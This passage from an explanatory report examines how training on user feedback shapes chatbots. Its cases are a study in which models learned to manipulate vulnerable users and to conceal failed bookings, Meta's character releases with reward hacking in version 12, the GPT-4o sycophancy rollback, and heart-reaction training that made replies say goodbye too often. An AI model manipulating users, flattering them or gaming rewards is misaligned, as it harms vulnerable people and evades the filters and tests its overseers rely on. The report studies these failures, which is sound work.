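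Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded harmful encouragement and had background notes implying they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to manipulate them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The selection of training examples may help explain this, because vulnerable users had 2% of the conversations but could account for up to about a third of the best-rated sixteenth.

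The model could learn to identify vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In another test, the notes differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that difference. When the opening situations were identical, it used the conversation itself to tell users apart, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

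The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce harmful behavior. It did improve the models' scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

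The experimenters also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler tactic, even though it could see the failed booking and had instructions to treat hiding the error as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the bad examples, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline cases that had passed. Filtering individual examples did not control what the model learned from the ones that remained, as in the coding experiment where a model trained only on honest solutions hacked more.

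Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but some of the situations were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky activities tended to turn out well for the users who tried them. The experiments also provide little evidence about longer plans. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it did over one or two.

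### Monthly releases at Meta

Later evidence comes from real users of Meta's AI characters, which people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025.

After each release, the team samples the new conversations, asks annotators to compare possible replies, and trains reward models on their choices. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the next version to write a single reply to each logged conversation history. Training scores only that reply, so it gives no direct credit for later effects. But when choosing example replies for an earlier stage of training, the team also used a prediction of whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes.

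Seven of the eight releases increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Meta measured *breadth*, which reflects how many days people used the characters, and *depth*, the amount of engagement among those who used them. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Recent data helped here too. In one test, two models started from the same checkpoint, but one trained on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The model trained on the latest conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both models wrote new replies during training, so the advantage came from having more recent conversations to reply to, not from more recent replies.

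Version 12 was trained too hard on a learned reward. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high rate, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The team now tries to keep this rate below 65%. This was reward hacking within single replies, and the live test exposed it, as we would expect from Cursor's argument.

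A smaller experiment suggests how one version's habits can pass to the next without any reward for them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but after 120 training steps the model's average number of emojis per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute this to the logged conversations, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. The reward model may also have favored a cheerful tone, which tends to come with emojis. If their explanation is right, a version that uses many emojis can lead its successors to use more, which would be cross-episode influence without steering.

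The weekly A/B tests could reward steering more directly. Each user gets one version for the test, and breadth increases if Monday's conversation brings that user back on Tuesday. A version could achieve this by being enjoyable or useful, but also by making people dependent on it. Meta also used A/B tests to choose its training methods, which affect every later version. For instance, it switched to a variant of GRPO after a test showed a 1.5% gain in breadth.

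Eight releases and a few tests of training methods exert far less selection pressure than population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma. Nie and colleagues also do not test whether any version reduced engagement early in the week in a way that led to a larger gain later. Daily results could help, because engagement with such a version should start below the baseline and finish above it. Moving its users to the old version afterward would show whether the gain came from a change in the users.

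### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, more slowly, making five major changes to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

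OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the new signal and the other changes.

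Before release, offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Two days after the rollout finished, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

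This case weakens the argument that real users expose cheating, because real users' ratings and the A/B test with real users both favored the sycophantic model. Wider use revealed the problem within days, but only after the model had reached everyone. In the simulated therapy conversations, users similarly rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's account describes the model being rewarded for pleasing answers, but gives no sign that the model was preparing users for later conversations.

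In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This proposed remedy could discourage flattery that people later regret. But like a reward for subscriptions that people renew months later, it could also favor a model that makes users attached to it. Engineers would need to distinguish satisfaction from dependence, which is hard to do from ratings or repeat visits.

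The April update also can't have caused all of ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had.

Some users' attachment to GPT-4o helped keep it in service, which is a form of cross-episode influence. Fortune (2026) reports that fans saved the model from retirement once and objected again when OpenAI set a new date of February 13, 2026. By then only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it each day. These events do not show that training had rewarded the model for creating that attachment.

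### One round of training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a case with a single round of training. Users of Meta's AI assistant can react to a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The team trained a reward model on a million logged examples to predict these reactions. They then trained chat models on a mix of its predictions and rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the predictions.

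| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million replies, and most people's reactions did not change.

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and logged replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models therefore learned to say goodbye, even though the farewell was probably not why people had left hearts. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

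Freezing the data did not prevent the exploit, as with other confounded logs. The exploit was also nearly the opposite of an investment in later episodes, because a model that ends conversations early gives up later chances to earn hearts. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts as the signal partly because they were associated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A company can choose a reward because it predicts long-term use, and the learner can still find a short-term way to earn that reward that reduces long-term use.

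### Recommenders trained on their own logs

Recommenders have learned from their own users' behavior for much longer. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that social media sites mostly used ordinary prediction models trained on people's viewing histories, although Google was working on recommenders that used reinforcement learning. They reported that over 70% of YouTube views came from the site's recommendations.

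It is harder to establish how much such systems have changed their audiences. Gilbert and colleagues ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's chosen measure of success. Even clear evidence that an audience had drifted would not show that a recommender had learned to steer it, because the audience drifted under every learning method in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 that found incentives for recommender systems to influence users, but an incentive does not show that a deployed system acted on it.

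A company can also steer its audience when its models do not. Gilbert and colleagues call it "human-driven RL" when a company strategically deploys algorithms to reach a goal and people make some of the decisions. YouTube, for example, aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers who keep whatever changes raise total viewing may favor ones that make people watch more in later months, even if each model only predicts what someone will watch next.
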